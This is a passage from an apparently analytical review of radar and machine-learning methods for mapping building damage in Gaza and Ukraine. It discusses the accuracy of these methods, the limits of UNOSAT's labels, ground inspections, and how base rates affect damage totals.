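The method also detected a smaller share of the damage in the first weeks, when demand for maps was high. It matched 45% of all UNOSAT's damaged locations as of 15 October 2023, 62% as of 26 November and 79% as of 1 April 2024. The counts are cumulative, so a building that the method missed on one pass could be detected on a later one. Some of those late detections may be due to a second strike nearby.

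By the end of October 2024, Scher and Van Den Hoek had marked 191,263 of Gaza's 330,079 mapped buildings, or 57.9%, as likely damaged or destroyed. Their images, taken at regular intervals, are particularly useful for showing when damage happened. During the six-day ceasefire of November 2023, the rate of new damage was 78% lower than in the first six weeks of the war. Some new damage still appeared in the data because the nearest images were from 22 and 29 November, and fighting continued until the 24th.

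The method doesn't grade damage, and users of the data can lose sight of this. *The destruction of Gaza* (Rinaldo, Alazzeh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the war's economic cost, with Scher and Van Den Hoek among its authors. Its summary states that 67.9% of the built-up area "has been destroyed", but the body of the paper describes the same 67.9% as damaged. The summary also states that 82% of each square kilometre of Gaza had been damaged. The study found damage somewhere in 82% of the one-kilometre squares, which is a much weaker claim.

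### A test that needs one new image

Racek and colleagues wanted a result from the first image after an attack, with a measure of how certain it was. They compute coherence only between consecutive images, 12 days apart, and record how much it changes from one pair to the next. For each pixel, they fit a trend to these changes by median regression and estimate the normal variation around it, using methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Otherwise, the large drop in coherence when a building falls would inflate the estimate of normal variation and make the drop look less unusual.

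The result is a p-value for every pixel in every 12-day period. This is the probability of a drop in coherence at least as large as the one observed if the pixel were only varying as usual. If a pixel's normal standard deviation is 0.08 and its coherence falls 0.24 below the trend, the drop is three standard deviations and the p-value is about 0.001. The data include 859,502 building pixels in Gaza, so a cut-off at three standard deviations would flag more than a thousand of them by chance in each period.

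Racek and colleagues combine the p-values of a building's pixels into one value using a harmonic mean, which gives the smallest p-values the most weight. If a building fills four pixels with p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.004, while the ordinary average is 0.38, too high to suggest damage. A building with one wrecked corner is therefore more likely to stand out than it would be with an ordinary average.

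The method did best on the explosion that destroyed much of Beirut's port in August 2020. It found 21 of the 22 port buildings that analysts had recorded as completely destroyed, with a precision of 86% in a sample where one building in 100 was destroyed. These were large buildings on an open waterfront, and a single blast destroyed them all.

The method did worse in Mariupol. With the cut-off that had worked best in Beirut, it found 43% of the 93 city-centre buildings that UNOSAT had confidently labelled as destroyed, with a precision of 80%. When Racek and colleagues chose the best cut-off for Mariupol, it found 62% of them, but precision fell to 69%. They call the method unsupervised because it doesn't learn from labels, but they needed labels to choose the cut-off.

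They recommend the method for fast surveys of large areas and for deciding where to buy sharper images. It costs very little to run, since the images are free and the Gaza analysis took about two hours on one computer. They advise against using it to find a few destroyed buildings spread over a wide area, because false alarms could outnumber the real cases. Scattered precision strikes leave this kind of damage.

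### Backscatter and the Pixel-Wise T-Test

Many researchers process satellite images on Google Earth Engine, a cloud service that holds Sentinel-1's backscatter but not its phase, so they cannot compute coherence there. Backscatter, however, keeps the 10-metre grid and is quick to process. Ballinger also argues that coherence's sensitivity to movements of a few centimetres can be a weakness, because many of the changes it picks up aren't damage.

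Ballinger's method, the Pixel-Wise T-Test, compares a pixel's average backscatter before a war with its average afterwards, and divides the difference by the amount of variation to expect. In its usual form, a t-test of this kind is:

t = (M₂ − M₁) ÷ √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

M₁ is the average in the year before the war, and M₂ is the average in the two months under study. s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for the two periods, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, about 30 and 5.

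Suppose a pixel on a house had an average backscatter of −6 decibels before the war and −9 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both periods. The denominator is √(2.25/30 + 2.25/5), or about 0.72, so t is −3/0.72, or about −4.1. Now suppose a pixel on a railway station shows the same fall of 3 decibels, but its standard deviation is 4 because trains come and go. Its t is only about −1.6, because the station's echo changes a great deal even in peacetime.

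Sentinel-1 sends out waves that vibrate vertically and records the vertical and horizontal parts of the echo. It passes over a place both northbound and southbound. Ballinger calculates t for each of the four combinations and keeps the largest, ignoring the sign because an echo may get stronger or weaker. He then averages the pixel values over each building's footprint and compares the average with a threshold.

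Ballinger presents t-values as a principled basis for the threshold, since statisticians know how often a given value occurs by chance. But the method keeps the largest of four t-values, which weakens this argument because an intact pixel has four chances to look unusual. In the tests, Ballinger chose the threshold that best matched the UN's labels.

Ballinger's tests were large for this field, matching UNOSAT's damage points to 633,199 building footprints in 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. Every building without a point was treated as undamaged. The main result is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one. It was 0.88 for the eight Ukrainian cities together and 0.81 for Gaza.

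| City | Buildings damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa | 45.4% | 0.77 | 64% | 91% |
| Gaza | 33.9% | 0.81 | 53% | 82% |
| Mariupol | 31.4% | 0.72 | 59% | 86% |
| Mosul | 11.5% | 0.76 | 39% | 46% |
| Chernihiv | 3.3% | 0.88 | 46% | 55% |
| Kharkiv | 0.9% | 0.82 | 25% | 32% |

The combined figure for Ukraine, 0.88, matches that of the best single city, Chernihiv, and the other seven cities range from 0.72 to 0.87. The combined figure is probably this high because it includes comparisons between cities. It is easier to rank a ruin in Mariupol above an intact house in Kharkiv than above an intact house on the same street in Mariupol. The single-city figures are a better guide to how well the method identifies damaged houses within one town.

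Ballinger also weighted these scores by building area, so large buildings count for more than small ones. Even so, precision was lower than recall in most of the 12 cities. Chernihiv had a high AUC, but more than half of the building area flagged there was a false alarm.

Most false alarms were close to real damage. Their median distance from a damaged building was 31 metres, compared with 175 metres for buildings that the method correctly left unflagged. Ballinger suggests that rubble may have changed the radar echo from neighbouring buildings, that the pixels were too coarse, or that the neighbouring buildings had wall damage that UNOSAT's analysts could not see from above. Ballinger considers these errors less serious than flagging whole districts by mistake. That is reasonable for mapping damage across a city, but not for an investigator who has to decide which of two neighbouring houses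 was damaged.

The method does better at identifying damaged areas than damaged buildings. When Ballinger tested whether it could tell which 500-metre squares contained any damage, the F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.52 for single buildings at one threshold for all cities. Together, the average t-value, the number of buildings in each square and the city explain 63% of the variation in the number of damaged buildings per square, on a logarithmic scale. Ballinger attributes this to the t-value alone, which overstates its contribution.

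### A random forest for Ukraine

Dietrich and colleagues also used backscatter, but they trained a program to recognise damage. They started with 10,934 places that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed or severely damaged, spread across 18 areas of Ukraine. UNOSAT's marks show only that the damage happened before the date of a photograph, so the researchers had to turn them into training examples.

For each place, the researchers collected radar echoes from a reference year, February 2020 to February 2021, and from a later three-month window. They labelled the window undamaged if it ended before the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, and damaged if it ended after UNOSAT's photograph. They discarded the windows in between, because nobody could tell whether the building had been damaged yet. Each place could therefore supply both damaged and undamaged examples, in different seasons.

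They summarised the echoes in each period with seven numbers, including the lowest, highest, average and standard deviation, separately for the vertical and horizontal parts of the echo. They gave the resulting 28 numbers per example to a random forest of 50 decision trees, which produced a damage score between 0 and 1 for each 10-metre pixel. They averaged each pixel's scores across the satellite's different tracks, then averaged the pixels over each building's footprint, giving more weight to pixels that overlapped it more.

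The researchers trained the forest on four areas, including Mariupol and Rubizhne, and tested it on the other 14. This is a stricter test than randomly splitting data from the same city.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.1% | 84.6% | 22.0% |
| 0.655 | 90.3% | 46.5% | 2.7% |

Dietrich and colleagues chose the higher threshold to reach 90% precision. At that setting the method misses more than half of the destroyed and severely damaged places. Users of their online tool can change the threshold. Precision would be lower in a region with less damage than the test data, in which about a third of the examples were damaged. The researchers used the higher threshold to estimate that more than 400,000 buildings in Ukraine were damaged in the first two years of the war.

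Each score covers one pixel, a small square of ground. UNOSAT's marks can be slightly out of place, so the researchers took the highest score among the nine pixels around each mark. A correct result therefore means that the forest flagged something within a 30-metre square, which might be the building next door. Dietrich and colleagues write that their method cannot confirm damage to an individual building.

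The building footprints also introduce errors. Dietrich and colleagues took them from Overture Maps, which combines volunteers' drawings with outlines that Microsoft's software detected in photographs. They found that Overture omitted a shopping centre near Chernihiv and mapped boats in Zaporizhzhia and aircraft at Hostomel as buildings.

### Statistics or machine learning

Of these four methods, only Dietrich and colleagues' random forest uses machine learning. It learned from thousands of labelled examples which combinations of numbers go with damage. Scher and Van Den Hoek, Racek and colleagues, and Ballinger each use a statistical formula they wrote themselves and a threshold they may tune with labels.

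| Method | Measures | Type | Grid | Images after the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Ecology's Gaza maps | Coherence | Statistics | 40 m | One, and a second to confirm |
| Racek and colleagues' test | Coherence | Statistics | 10 m, from 20 m data | One |
| Pixel-Wise T-Test | Backscatter | Statistics | 10 m | About five, over two months |
| ETH Zurich random forest | Backscatter | Machine learning | 10 m | Three months' worth |

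Simple statistical methods have two advantages in a disputed war. Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the arithmetic for a single pixel, and the methods don't need examples of damage from the same region. Ballinger illustrates the second advantage with Mueller and colleagues' photograph-based network for Syria. When they trained it on Aleppo alone, its AUC in Raqqa fell from 0.87 to 0.58, while the T-Test reached 0.77 there without any training. The two evaluations used different units and labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

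Machine learning can do better where there are good local labels. The random forest outscored the T-Test when Dietrich and colleagues ran both on their own test areas. *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* applies a neural network to a series of coherence values. In *InSAR+*, Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026) are testing whether other kinds of data and training without labels improve the Gaza maps. A study of Ukraine, reported by GIS Resources in *Researchers Integrate Optical and Radar Satellite Data for Conflict Damage Detection* (2026), combined radar with optical images.

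### Where radar fails

Small buildings are the most common problem. In Ballinger's 12 cities, 26% of the buildings were smaller than one 10-metre pixel, and 62% were smaller than two pixels. The echo of a small house mixes with echoes from the yard, the street and the house next door. Dietrich and colleagues left out every building under 50 square metres, which removed more than 11 million of the 26.5 million buildings in their Ukrainian data. Many of those were presumably sheds and garages, but some were homes.

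Crops and other plants can cause both false detections and missed damage. A field can look very different from one season to the next, and Dietrich and colleagues' raw maps wrongly show damage across farmland around Chernihiv. They remove these errors by keeping only the pixels that overlap buildings. Plants also lower coherence in peacetime, so damage causes a smaller drop. For this reason, Scher and Van Den Hoek could not monitor the areas around 14.4% of Gaza's buildings, mostly where buildings were sparse. Elsewhere, they were more likely to miss damage among orchards and greenhouses than in built-up streets.

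In dense city blocks, coherence is high and steady, so damage is easier to detect but harder to assign to a particular building. Several buildings share a pixel, and tall ones can block the pulse from reaching lower ones behind them. Because the satellite measures distance at a slant, the top of a tower can also appear over the building in front of it.

Steep ground distorts the echo in a similar way. A slope facing the satellite looks brighter than flat ground, and one facing away looks darker or is in shadow. Earth Engine corrects the position of Sentinel-1's pixels for the terrain but not their brightness. Dietrich and colleagues warn that their method may be less reliable in mountain towns, and they have tested it only in Ukraine, where most cities are fairly flat.

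Construction and repairs can look like damage in radar data. In Scher and Van Den Hoek's peacetime test, the method flagged a group of buildings in Gaza where builders had finished the roofs. In Ukraine, Dietrich and colleagues found far more damage in the regions away from the front than the World Bank did, and they attribute most of the difference to construction and other ordinary changes. Racek and colleagues wrongly flagged an average of 9 buildings per period in Beirut before the port explosion and 13 after it, probably because people were rebuilding.

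All these methods need a record of what was normal. Racek and colleagues' method needs about eight earlier images, or three months' worth. The T-Test and the random forest use a full year of images, which should be from peacetime. Ballinger had no peaceful year to use in Syria and Iraq because the fighting had started long before, and this probably explains some of the lower scores there. Satellite problems can also leave gaps in the record. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021, and in April 2024 a thruster fault made the other stray further from its usual track. Partly because of this, Scher and Van Den Hoek used only 61 of the 97 images available for their study period.

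Light damage is often invisible to radar. A broken window or a small hole in a roof changes little of what a 10-metre pixel reflects. Dietrich and colleagues left out the 5,614 places that UNOSAT had graded as moderately damaged, about a third of the total, because they doubted that the damage would show. An explosion inside a building can be just as hard to detect. If the outer walls survive, they still form a corner with the street, and most of the echo remains.

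Radar can sometimes detect damage that photographs taken from above miss, because its pulses hit the sides of buildings. Scher and Van Den Hoek point out that a blast can crack a façade or leave a building leaning while the roof looks whole. Such damage may lower coherence, though neither their maps nor UNOSAT's have been checked on the ground. In a test like Ballinger's, where the labels come from photographs, correctly detecting this damage counts as a false alarm.

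## What damage maps are checked against

Most damage maps are tested against the judgments of analysts who marked damaged buildings in satellite photographs. Researchers often call these judgments "ground truth", even though nobody collected them on the ground. Ballinger's radar method reached a recall of 82% in Gaza, meaning it flagged 82%, by building area, of the damage that UNOSAT's analysts saw in photographs. Its recall did not fall if it missed a wrecked building that the analysts had also overlooked.

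*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 datasets for training programs to assess disaster damage from the air, including xBD. People labelled all 11 from images alone. Inspectors visit damaged houses after a disaster, but privacy rules and limits on sharing between agencies often keep their records from researchers. In a war there may be no inspectors.

### How UNOSAT makes its maps

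UNOSAT supplied the labels for most of the war studies described so far, and its analysts find damage by eye. Most of the experts at the European Union's emergency mapping service do the same, according to Cioppa and colleagues.

In a methodology sheet on Gaza, UNOSAT (2025) explains that its analysts compare images from different dates and grade damaged buildings as destroyed, severely damaged or moderately damaged. They base their confidence in each grade on how much damage they can see and on other signs, such as debris. The sheet gives no rule for separating severe from moderate damage, so an outsider cannot check a borderline case. UNOSAT publishes the results as map points, not building outlines.

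A computer adds a fourth class, "possibly damaged", for any structure within 75 metres of an impact crater or 15 metres of a damaged building, even if an analyst saw no damage to it. Based on UNOSAT's percentages, Gaza had about 245,000 structures, or roughly 680 per square kilometre. A circle with a 75-metre radius covers about 1.8 hectares, so one crater could add a dozen buildings to the class on average, and more in a city.

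UNOSAT also estimates how many housing units are damaged, using 2017 Palestinian census data for the number of homes in each building. It counts all the homes in a destroyed or severely damaged building, up to half of those in a moderately damaged one, and up to a fifth of those in a possibly damaged one.

UNOSAT's October 2025 damage map of Gaza compares photographs with 30-centimetre pixels to images from 16 earlier dates, three of them before the war. Although it was made two years into the war, it carries a warning that the analysis is preliminary and "has not yet been validated in the field" (UNOSAT, 2025).

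### The figures for Gaza

The October map shows Gaza on 11 October 2025, the day after the ceasefire took effect. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics has published figures up to 16 June 2026, as Altawell (2026) reports in *82% of Gaza buildings damaged in Israeli genocide, Palestinian statistics agency says*. *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 2 September 2026* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), attributes the 82% figure to UNOSAT.

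| | 8 July 2025 | 11 October 2025 | 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 102,067 | 123,464 | 134,422 |
| Severely damaged | 17,421 | 17,116 | 13,848 |
| Moderately damaged | 41,895 | 33,857 | 53,020 with the class below |
| Possibly damaged | 31,429 | 23,836 | |
| All affected structures | 192,812 | 198,273 | 201,290 |
| Share of all structures | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Damaged housing units | 282,904 | 320,622 | 328,627 |

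The bureau's statement, as Altawell reports it, gives no separate 2026 counts for moderate and possible damage, so the 53,020 is the total minus the other classes.

The share of affected structures has nearly stopped rising, but destruction has not. Between July and October 2025 the number of destroyed buildings rose by about 21,400, while the number of affected buildings rose by only about 5,500. Around 16,000 of the newly destroyed buildings must already have been in a lower class. (UNOSAT's map describes the rise in destroyed structures as 18%, although the two published counts give 21%. UNOSAT may have revised the July figure.)

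Without the "possibly damaged" class, the October share falls from 81% to about 71%. The lower figure is a better measure of the damage that analysts actually saw.

The percentage of buildings damaged also depends on how many buildings Gaza had. The Arab and International Organization to Construct in Palestine (AIOCP), which is surveying Gaza's housing on the ground, mapped more than 275,000 from aerial photographs taken in the first week of the war, according to its *Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026). Scher and Van Den Hoek's radar study used 330,079 building outlines. UNOSAT's 198,273 affected structures would be 72% of AIOCP's total and 60% of the outlines. The two counts probably differ on whether a shed or an extension is a separate building, so comparing percentages from different sources is risky.

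### How often people agree

UNOSAT's methodology sheet has no figure for how often two of its analysts agree. The best available evidence on agreement between labelers comes from American disasters. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied 187 people, all but eight of them school pupils, who graded buildings on the four-step scale used in xBD. One reviewer checked their labels, and then a committee agreed on a final label for each building.

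The committee changed 37% of the pupils' original labels for satellite images, which had 30-centimetre pixels, and 25% of those for sharper photographs from crewed aircraft. The single reviewer improved the labels, but the committee still changed 21% of those for satellite images, 14% for aircraft and 7% for drones.

UNOSAT's professional analysts would presumably do better than schoolchildren. The study is still useful because disagreement rose as the images got coarser, and professionals work from the same kind of satellite image. Its rates measure only how far the labels were from the committee's judgement, which was also based on images.

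Every xBD label got a basic check for obvious errors, and experts then reviewed a random 4%. Manzini and colleagues recommend having several people agree on a label. They cite an earlier test with 25 annotators, in which a majority vote beat independent review by experts.

### Damage that analysts miss from above

The earlier Manzini study compared satellite labels with labels from drone photographs, which are roughly ten times as sharp, for 15,814 buildings hit by three hurricanes. The labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings, based on the satellite image that agreed best with the drone label for each building. They differed for 32% when the comparison used the satellite image closest in date.

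Most of the disagreement concerned partial damage. Leaving aside buildings that the satellite labels put in other classes:

| Drone label | What the satellite labels said |
|---|---|
| Minor damage | About 57% undamaged, 43% minor |
| Major damage | About 70% undamaged or minor, 30% major |
| Destroyed | The total was within 5% of the drone total |

The totals for destroyed buildings match closely, which suggests that a count of collapsed houses is much more reliable than a count of damaged ones. But matching totals don't prove that both sets of labels mark the same buildings.

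Manzini and colleagues argue that a program's 10-point gain in agreement with image labels has little value if the labels disagree by 29%. I'm inclined to accept this for partial damage, but the claim is too strong for collapse, where the two sources nearly agree.

 

Two satellite photographs of the same building received different labels only 7.4% of the time. This figure probably understates how often independent readers would differ, because the committee looked at all the photographs of a building together before settling the labels. The drone label can also be wrong, since flooding and storm surge can ruin a house without leaving damage visible from above.

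### Comparisons with inspections on the ground

The same 2025 study found only two comparisons between damage labels from the air and inspections on the ground. Both tested software, and the study's researchers knew of none that tested human analysts. In one comparison, a program that analysed photographs reached an average precision of 0.81 or 0.86 on 830 inspected buildings, depending on how the inspectors' grades were converted to "damaged" or "undamaged". The comparison matched each inspection to any building within 20 metres, so some grades may belong to a neighbouring building.

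The other comparison covered 172 buildings in Beirut that engineers inspected after the 2020 port explosion. Radar maps from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology distinguished the inspectors' damage levels to some extent. Neither comparison came from a war or measured how much damage a trained analyst misses.

After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of visits to assess damage. People misread the damage, and agencies demolished houses that owners could have repaired. Manzini and colleagues take the case from a study by the US National Academies, which found that the agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

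The United Nations' *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* counts 371,888 destroyed or damaged housing units after 24 months of war, 16% more than UNOSAT's estimate for October 2025. Part of the gap may arise because UNOSAT counts only some of the homes in lightly damaged buildings, and part may be damage that its analysts could not see.

Israeli figures have been close to UNOSAT's at least once. In 2024 Israeli data put the number of structures damaged beyond repair at about 36,000, according to Israel National News, citing the news site Ynet. UNOSAT's count of destroyed buildings from the month before was similar. The agreement supports UNOSAT's estimate of the scale of destruction, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection would be, because the Israeli figure may also come from aerial images.

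AIOCP's survey, which began in January 2026, could provide a much better test. Its engineers visit buildings and grade them on whether they are structurally safe and fit to live in. Those criteria overlap only partly with what a satellite photograph shows.

| AIOCP class | What the engineers look for | Likely visibility from above |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Damage to doors, windows and finishes | Almost none |
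| Moderate | Damage to outer walls that carry no load | Poor, unless debris lies beside the building |
| Severe | Damage to columns, beams, floor slabs or load-bearing walls | Poor if the roof is intact |
| Destroyed | Near-total loss of structural integrity, beyond repair | Good if the building has collapsed, poor if it still stands |

The last column is inferred from how satellites photograph buildings, because AIOCP has not published such a comparison. A building that still stands can be beyond repair. Al-Monitor's *With reconstruction stalled, Gazans shelter in buildings at risk of collapse* (2026) describes a Gaza City apartment block that tilted when its foundations collapsed after Israeli airstrikes. Heba Arafat, who lives there, walks uphill across her living room. An engineer would notice the danger at once, but to an analyst looking straight down, the roof might appear slightly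 out of place.

### Defects that labels pass on to models

A program trained on UNOSAT's points also learns their faults. The most obvious problem is the "possibly damaged" class. Cioppa and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat such a class like the others, and cite a dataset paper that recommends counting its buildings as intact. In Gaza that choice affected 23,836 buildings, or 12% of the October total.

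The 15-metre rule makes the class particularly unsuitable for training. A program trained to count these buildings as damaged learns that a house beside a ruin is damaged, whatever it looks like. Guo and colleagues found programs making the same mistake after natural disasters. The labels would also make a coarse radar map seem more accurate in testing than it is, because a large pixel that spreads damage from a ruin to its neighbours would often match the labels. Dietrich and colleagues avoided the problem in Ukraine by training only on destroyed and severely damaged places.

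Points are hard to match to buildings. In Chernihiv, Dietrich and colleagues found a point with no building outline under it and several points inside a single outline. Ballinger matched points to outlines with a tolerance of 10 metres. The outlines came from Microsoft's software, which finds about 85% of buildings in Europe and the Middle East. If the software missed a destroyed house, the point for that house may be matched to the intact house next door, and a program that classifies both houses correctly will then score lower.

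The date on a damage point is the date of the satellite image, not the date of the strike. UNOSAT's images of 8 July and 11 October 2025 are 95 days apart, so if a building fell between them, the date is known only to within 95 days. Dietrich and colleagues discarded such periods, and researchers who keep them will have some wrong labels.

A building may have no UNOSAT damage point because the analyst found no damage, because the damage was invisible from above, or because the building lies outside the area UNOSAT examined. Ballinger counted every unmarked building in the data as undamaged. Dietrich and colleagues took all their undamaged examples from before the invasion. These are more reliable, but the resulting false-alarm rate of 2.7% applies to peacetime, as does the rate from Scher and Van Den Hoek's pre-war test.

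The labels also come mostly from places that had been hit. Ballinger chose only cities that UNOSAT had assessed and where at least 0.5% of buildings were damaged. This is a sensible way to get enough examples, but it leaves out towns with one or two damaged buildings.

### What inspectors can still check

Inspectors who can reach a building can check for damage that a photograph hides, such as cracked columns and burnt rooms, and whether anyone can live there. AIOCP has 60 field teams with 120 engineers, who record their findings on mobile devices. Residents can review the results for their homes and send in corrections. Rubble, unexploded munitions, poor internet and a shortage of tablets and power supplies slow the work. Gaza's public works ministry has separately recorded 154,000 damaged units, according to Alray Agency's *الأشغال بغزة* (2026), less than half the number that UNOSAT's method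 gives for June.

The engineers cannot choose a representative sample. Israel's military still controls about 60% of the territory, according to *Satellite photos show how Israeli forces have erased Gaza towns* (Associated Press, 2026). For Rafah, AIOCP reported no field assessments by the end of March and took its statistics from aerial images. An error rate measured where engineers have access may not hold elsewhere.

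Buildings can also change between the satellite image and the ground visit. The number of destroyed buildings rose by about 11,000, or 9%, between the October 2025 map and June 2026, almost entirely after the ceasefire. A house that an analyst correctly graded as moderately damaged in October may have been destroyed by the time an engineer visited in March. A fair comparison would use a satellite image taken close to the day of the visit and count only buildings that had not changed in between.

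In some places there is nothing left to inspect. The Associated Press reports that Israeli forces have razed Rafah and other towns and, in places, ploughed away the rubble. AIOCP's survey has one category for levelled buildings and another for those that left no trace. The aerial photographs from October 2023 can show that a building once stood on a plot that is now empty, and later satellite images can narrow down when it disappeared. But an engineer can no longer tell whether a shell had wrecked the building before the bulldozers came, or whether its owner could have repaired it.

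Evidence can also disappear while access remains blocked. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, has received reports of demolitions at schools and other UN buildings in areas under Israeli military control since the ceasefire. It cannot get in to verify them, according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026).

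## What an accuracy score says about a building and about a total

Even if every reference label were correct, a damage map could give the right number of damaged buildings but list the wrong ones, or list mostly the right ones but give an inaccurate number. Which happens depends mostly on the base rate, the true share of buildings that are damaged.

### The same program in three cities

*An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* gives error rates for the random forest that Dietrich and colleagues trained for Ukraine. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 46.5% of the damaged places in their test and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the undamaged ones. Here are the same rates applied to three imaginary cities of 100,000 buildings each.

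| Share damaged | Damaged buildings | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 230 | 2,690 | 2,920 | 8% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,325 | 2,565 | 4,890 | 48% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 23,250 | 1,350 | 24,600 | 95% |

In the city with 5% damage, the program misses 2,675 damaged buildings and flags 2,565 intact ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so its total is only 110 short of the true count. A newspaper could correctly report "about 4,900 damaged buildings", but if it printed the addresses, more than half would be those of intact buildings.

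In the half-destroyed city, by contrast, the list is good, since 19 of every 20 flagged buildings are damaged, but the total is less than half the true number. In the city with 0.5% damage, 11 of every 12 flagged buildings are intact, and the total is nearly six times too high.

With these error rates, the total is exactly right only if 4.8% of buildings are damaged. The program overcounts when the share is lower and undercounts when it is higher. Changing the threshold only changes the share at which the total is right. At Dietrich and colleagues' lower threshold, where recall is 84.6% and the false-alarm rate is 22%, that share is about 59%. The program would then count some 25,000 damaged buildings in the city with 5% damage.

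These cities are only illustrations. Dietrich and colleagues measured the rates at points UNOSAT had marked, and the rates for whole buildings would be different.

The effect of the base rate shows up in real results. Ballinger's software page, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, has later and longer test results than his paper. In Gaza, the share of buildings with UNOSAT damage points rose from 34% in the paper's January 2024 data to 57% in the page's May 2024 data. The method's area under the curve (AUC) rose only from 0.81 to 0.83, but its precision rose from 53% to 70%.

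Kremenchuk, in central Ukraine, is at the other extreme. UNOSAT marked about 30 of its 27,497 buildings as damaged. The T-Test's AUC there is 0.93, the highest of the 23 places on the page, but its precision is below 3%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98.8%, while a program that flagged nothing would score about 99.9%.

A low base rate doesn't always mean low precision. In Bucha, only 1.6% of buildings were damaged, yet precision was 98%. Ballinger weights his scores by building area, so a few large damaged buildings may explain much of that figure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one town's error rates apply in another.

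### Correcting a total

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population for a disease with an imperfect test. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes their solution, often called the Rogan–Gladen correction. If R is the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then:

flagged share = F + (R − F) × true share

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − F) ÷ (R − F)

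In the city with 5% damage, the program flags 4.89% of the buildings. The corrected share is (0.0489 − 0.027) ÷ (0.465 − 0.027) = 0.05, which matches the true share. In the half-destroyed city, the formula corrects 24.6% to 50%. But it corrects only the total. The first city's list still includes the same 2,565 intact buildings, and the formula can't identify them.

The correction also depends on how accurately the two error rates are known. Suppose someone measured the 2.7% false-alarm rate by checking 1,000 intact buildings, 27 of which the program had flagged. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.7% to 3.7%. In the city with 5% damage, the corrected total could then be anywhere from about 2,800 to 7,100 buildings. In the half-destroyed city, the same uncertainty moves the total by only about 1,000 either way, and errors in recall matter much more.

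Where damage is rare, the correction can produce a negative total. If the false-alarm rate were really 3.7%, the formula would give the city with 0.5% damage about minus 1,800 damaged buildings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, uses the same correction and sets negative results to zero. To find the range of plausible totals, it repeats the correction 10,000 times, each time redrawing both the sample and the error rates at random. Estimates of war damage could do the same. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on drug discovery, recommends a similar procedure and warns that the range can be too wide to be useful if the classifier is weak.

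Error rates used to correct a damage total have to come from the same place and period as the total. By April 2024, Scher and Van Den Hoek's coherence method had matched 79% of UNOSAT's damaged locations in Gaza. They told Dietrich and colleagues privately that the figure for their Ukraine maps was about 60%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Dietrich's team reported this to its reviewers in the published *Peer Review File*. Using the Gaza figure to correct a total for a badly damaged Ukrainian city would give a result about a quarter too low. The share matched can also change during a war, and in mid-October 2023 the same method had matched only 45% of the damaged locations in Gaza.

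The safest way to get local rates is to draw a random sample of buildings from the mapped area and have people check them in sharp photographs or on the ground. The sample has to include many buildings that the program didn't flag. In the city with 5% damage, fewer than 3% of the unflagged buildings are damaged, so people who checked 100 of them would find about three that were damaged.

Changes over time need correcting too. If the error rates stay the same between two dates, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels out the false alarms, but the difference still understates the true change. A rise in true damage from 5% to 10% would appear as a rise in the flagged share from 4.9% to 7.1%. If the error rates change, perhaps because builders have started work across the city, some of the apparent new damage will be false.

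### The estimate for Ukraine

Dietrich and colleagues estimate that more than 400,000 Ukrainian buildings were probably damaged in the first two years of the war, or 2.7% of the country's 15 million buildings larger than 50 square metres. Their program's false-alarm rate, the share of undamaged test points it wrongly flagged in 2021, is also 2.7%, but the match is a coincidence.

Putting both figures into the correction formula would give an estimate of no damaged buildings anywhere in Ukraine. This absurd result arises because the published error rates don't apply to the finished list of buildings. Dietrich and colleagues made the list by scoring every building in 12 three-month windows, four before the invasion and eight after it. They counted a building as damaged if its score reached the threshold in at least one window after the invasion and in none before it.

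Eight windows give more chances to find a damaged building, but also more chances to flag an intact one by mistake. If the windows were independent, a false-alarm rate of 2.7% in each would flag about 20% of intact buildings at least once. The real rate must be far lower, because the program flagged only 2.7% of all buildings, damaged and intact. Two steps probably kept it down. Each building's score is an average over its whole footprint, which dilutes a single odd pixel, whereas the test used the highest of nine pixels. The check against 2021 also removes buildings whose echoes were already changing before the war, so the count may miss a house that was under construction in 2021 and shelled in 2022.

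Even a small error rate matters across a whole country. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of intact buildings over the two years, that would be nearly 150,000 buildings, more than a third of the estimate.

A comparison with the World Bank's estimate suggests where the false alarms are. The bank attributed about 95% of the cost of the damage to nine regions in or near the fighting. The excess in Dietrich and colleagues' count lies in regions further from the front, where most changes to buildings are ordinary, such as construction. Without those more distant regions, the two distributions agree fairly well, though the program found a smaller share of the damage in the Kharkiv region than the bank did, and a larger share in Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia.

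The national totals can't be compared directly because the World Bank counted 2.1 million damaged housing units, and one apartment block can contain dozens. Dietrich and colleagues admitted in the *Peer Review File* that they had at first misread the bank's figures, and switched to comparing how the damage was distributed.

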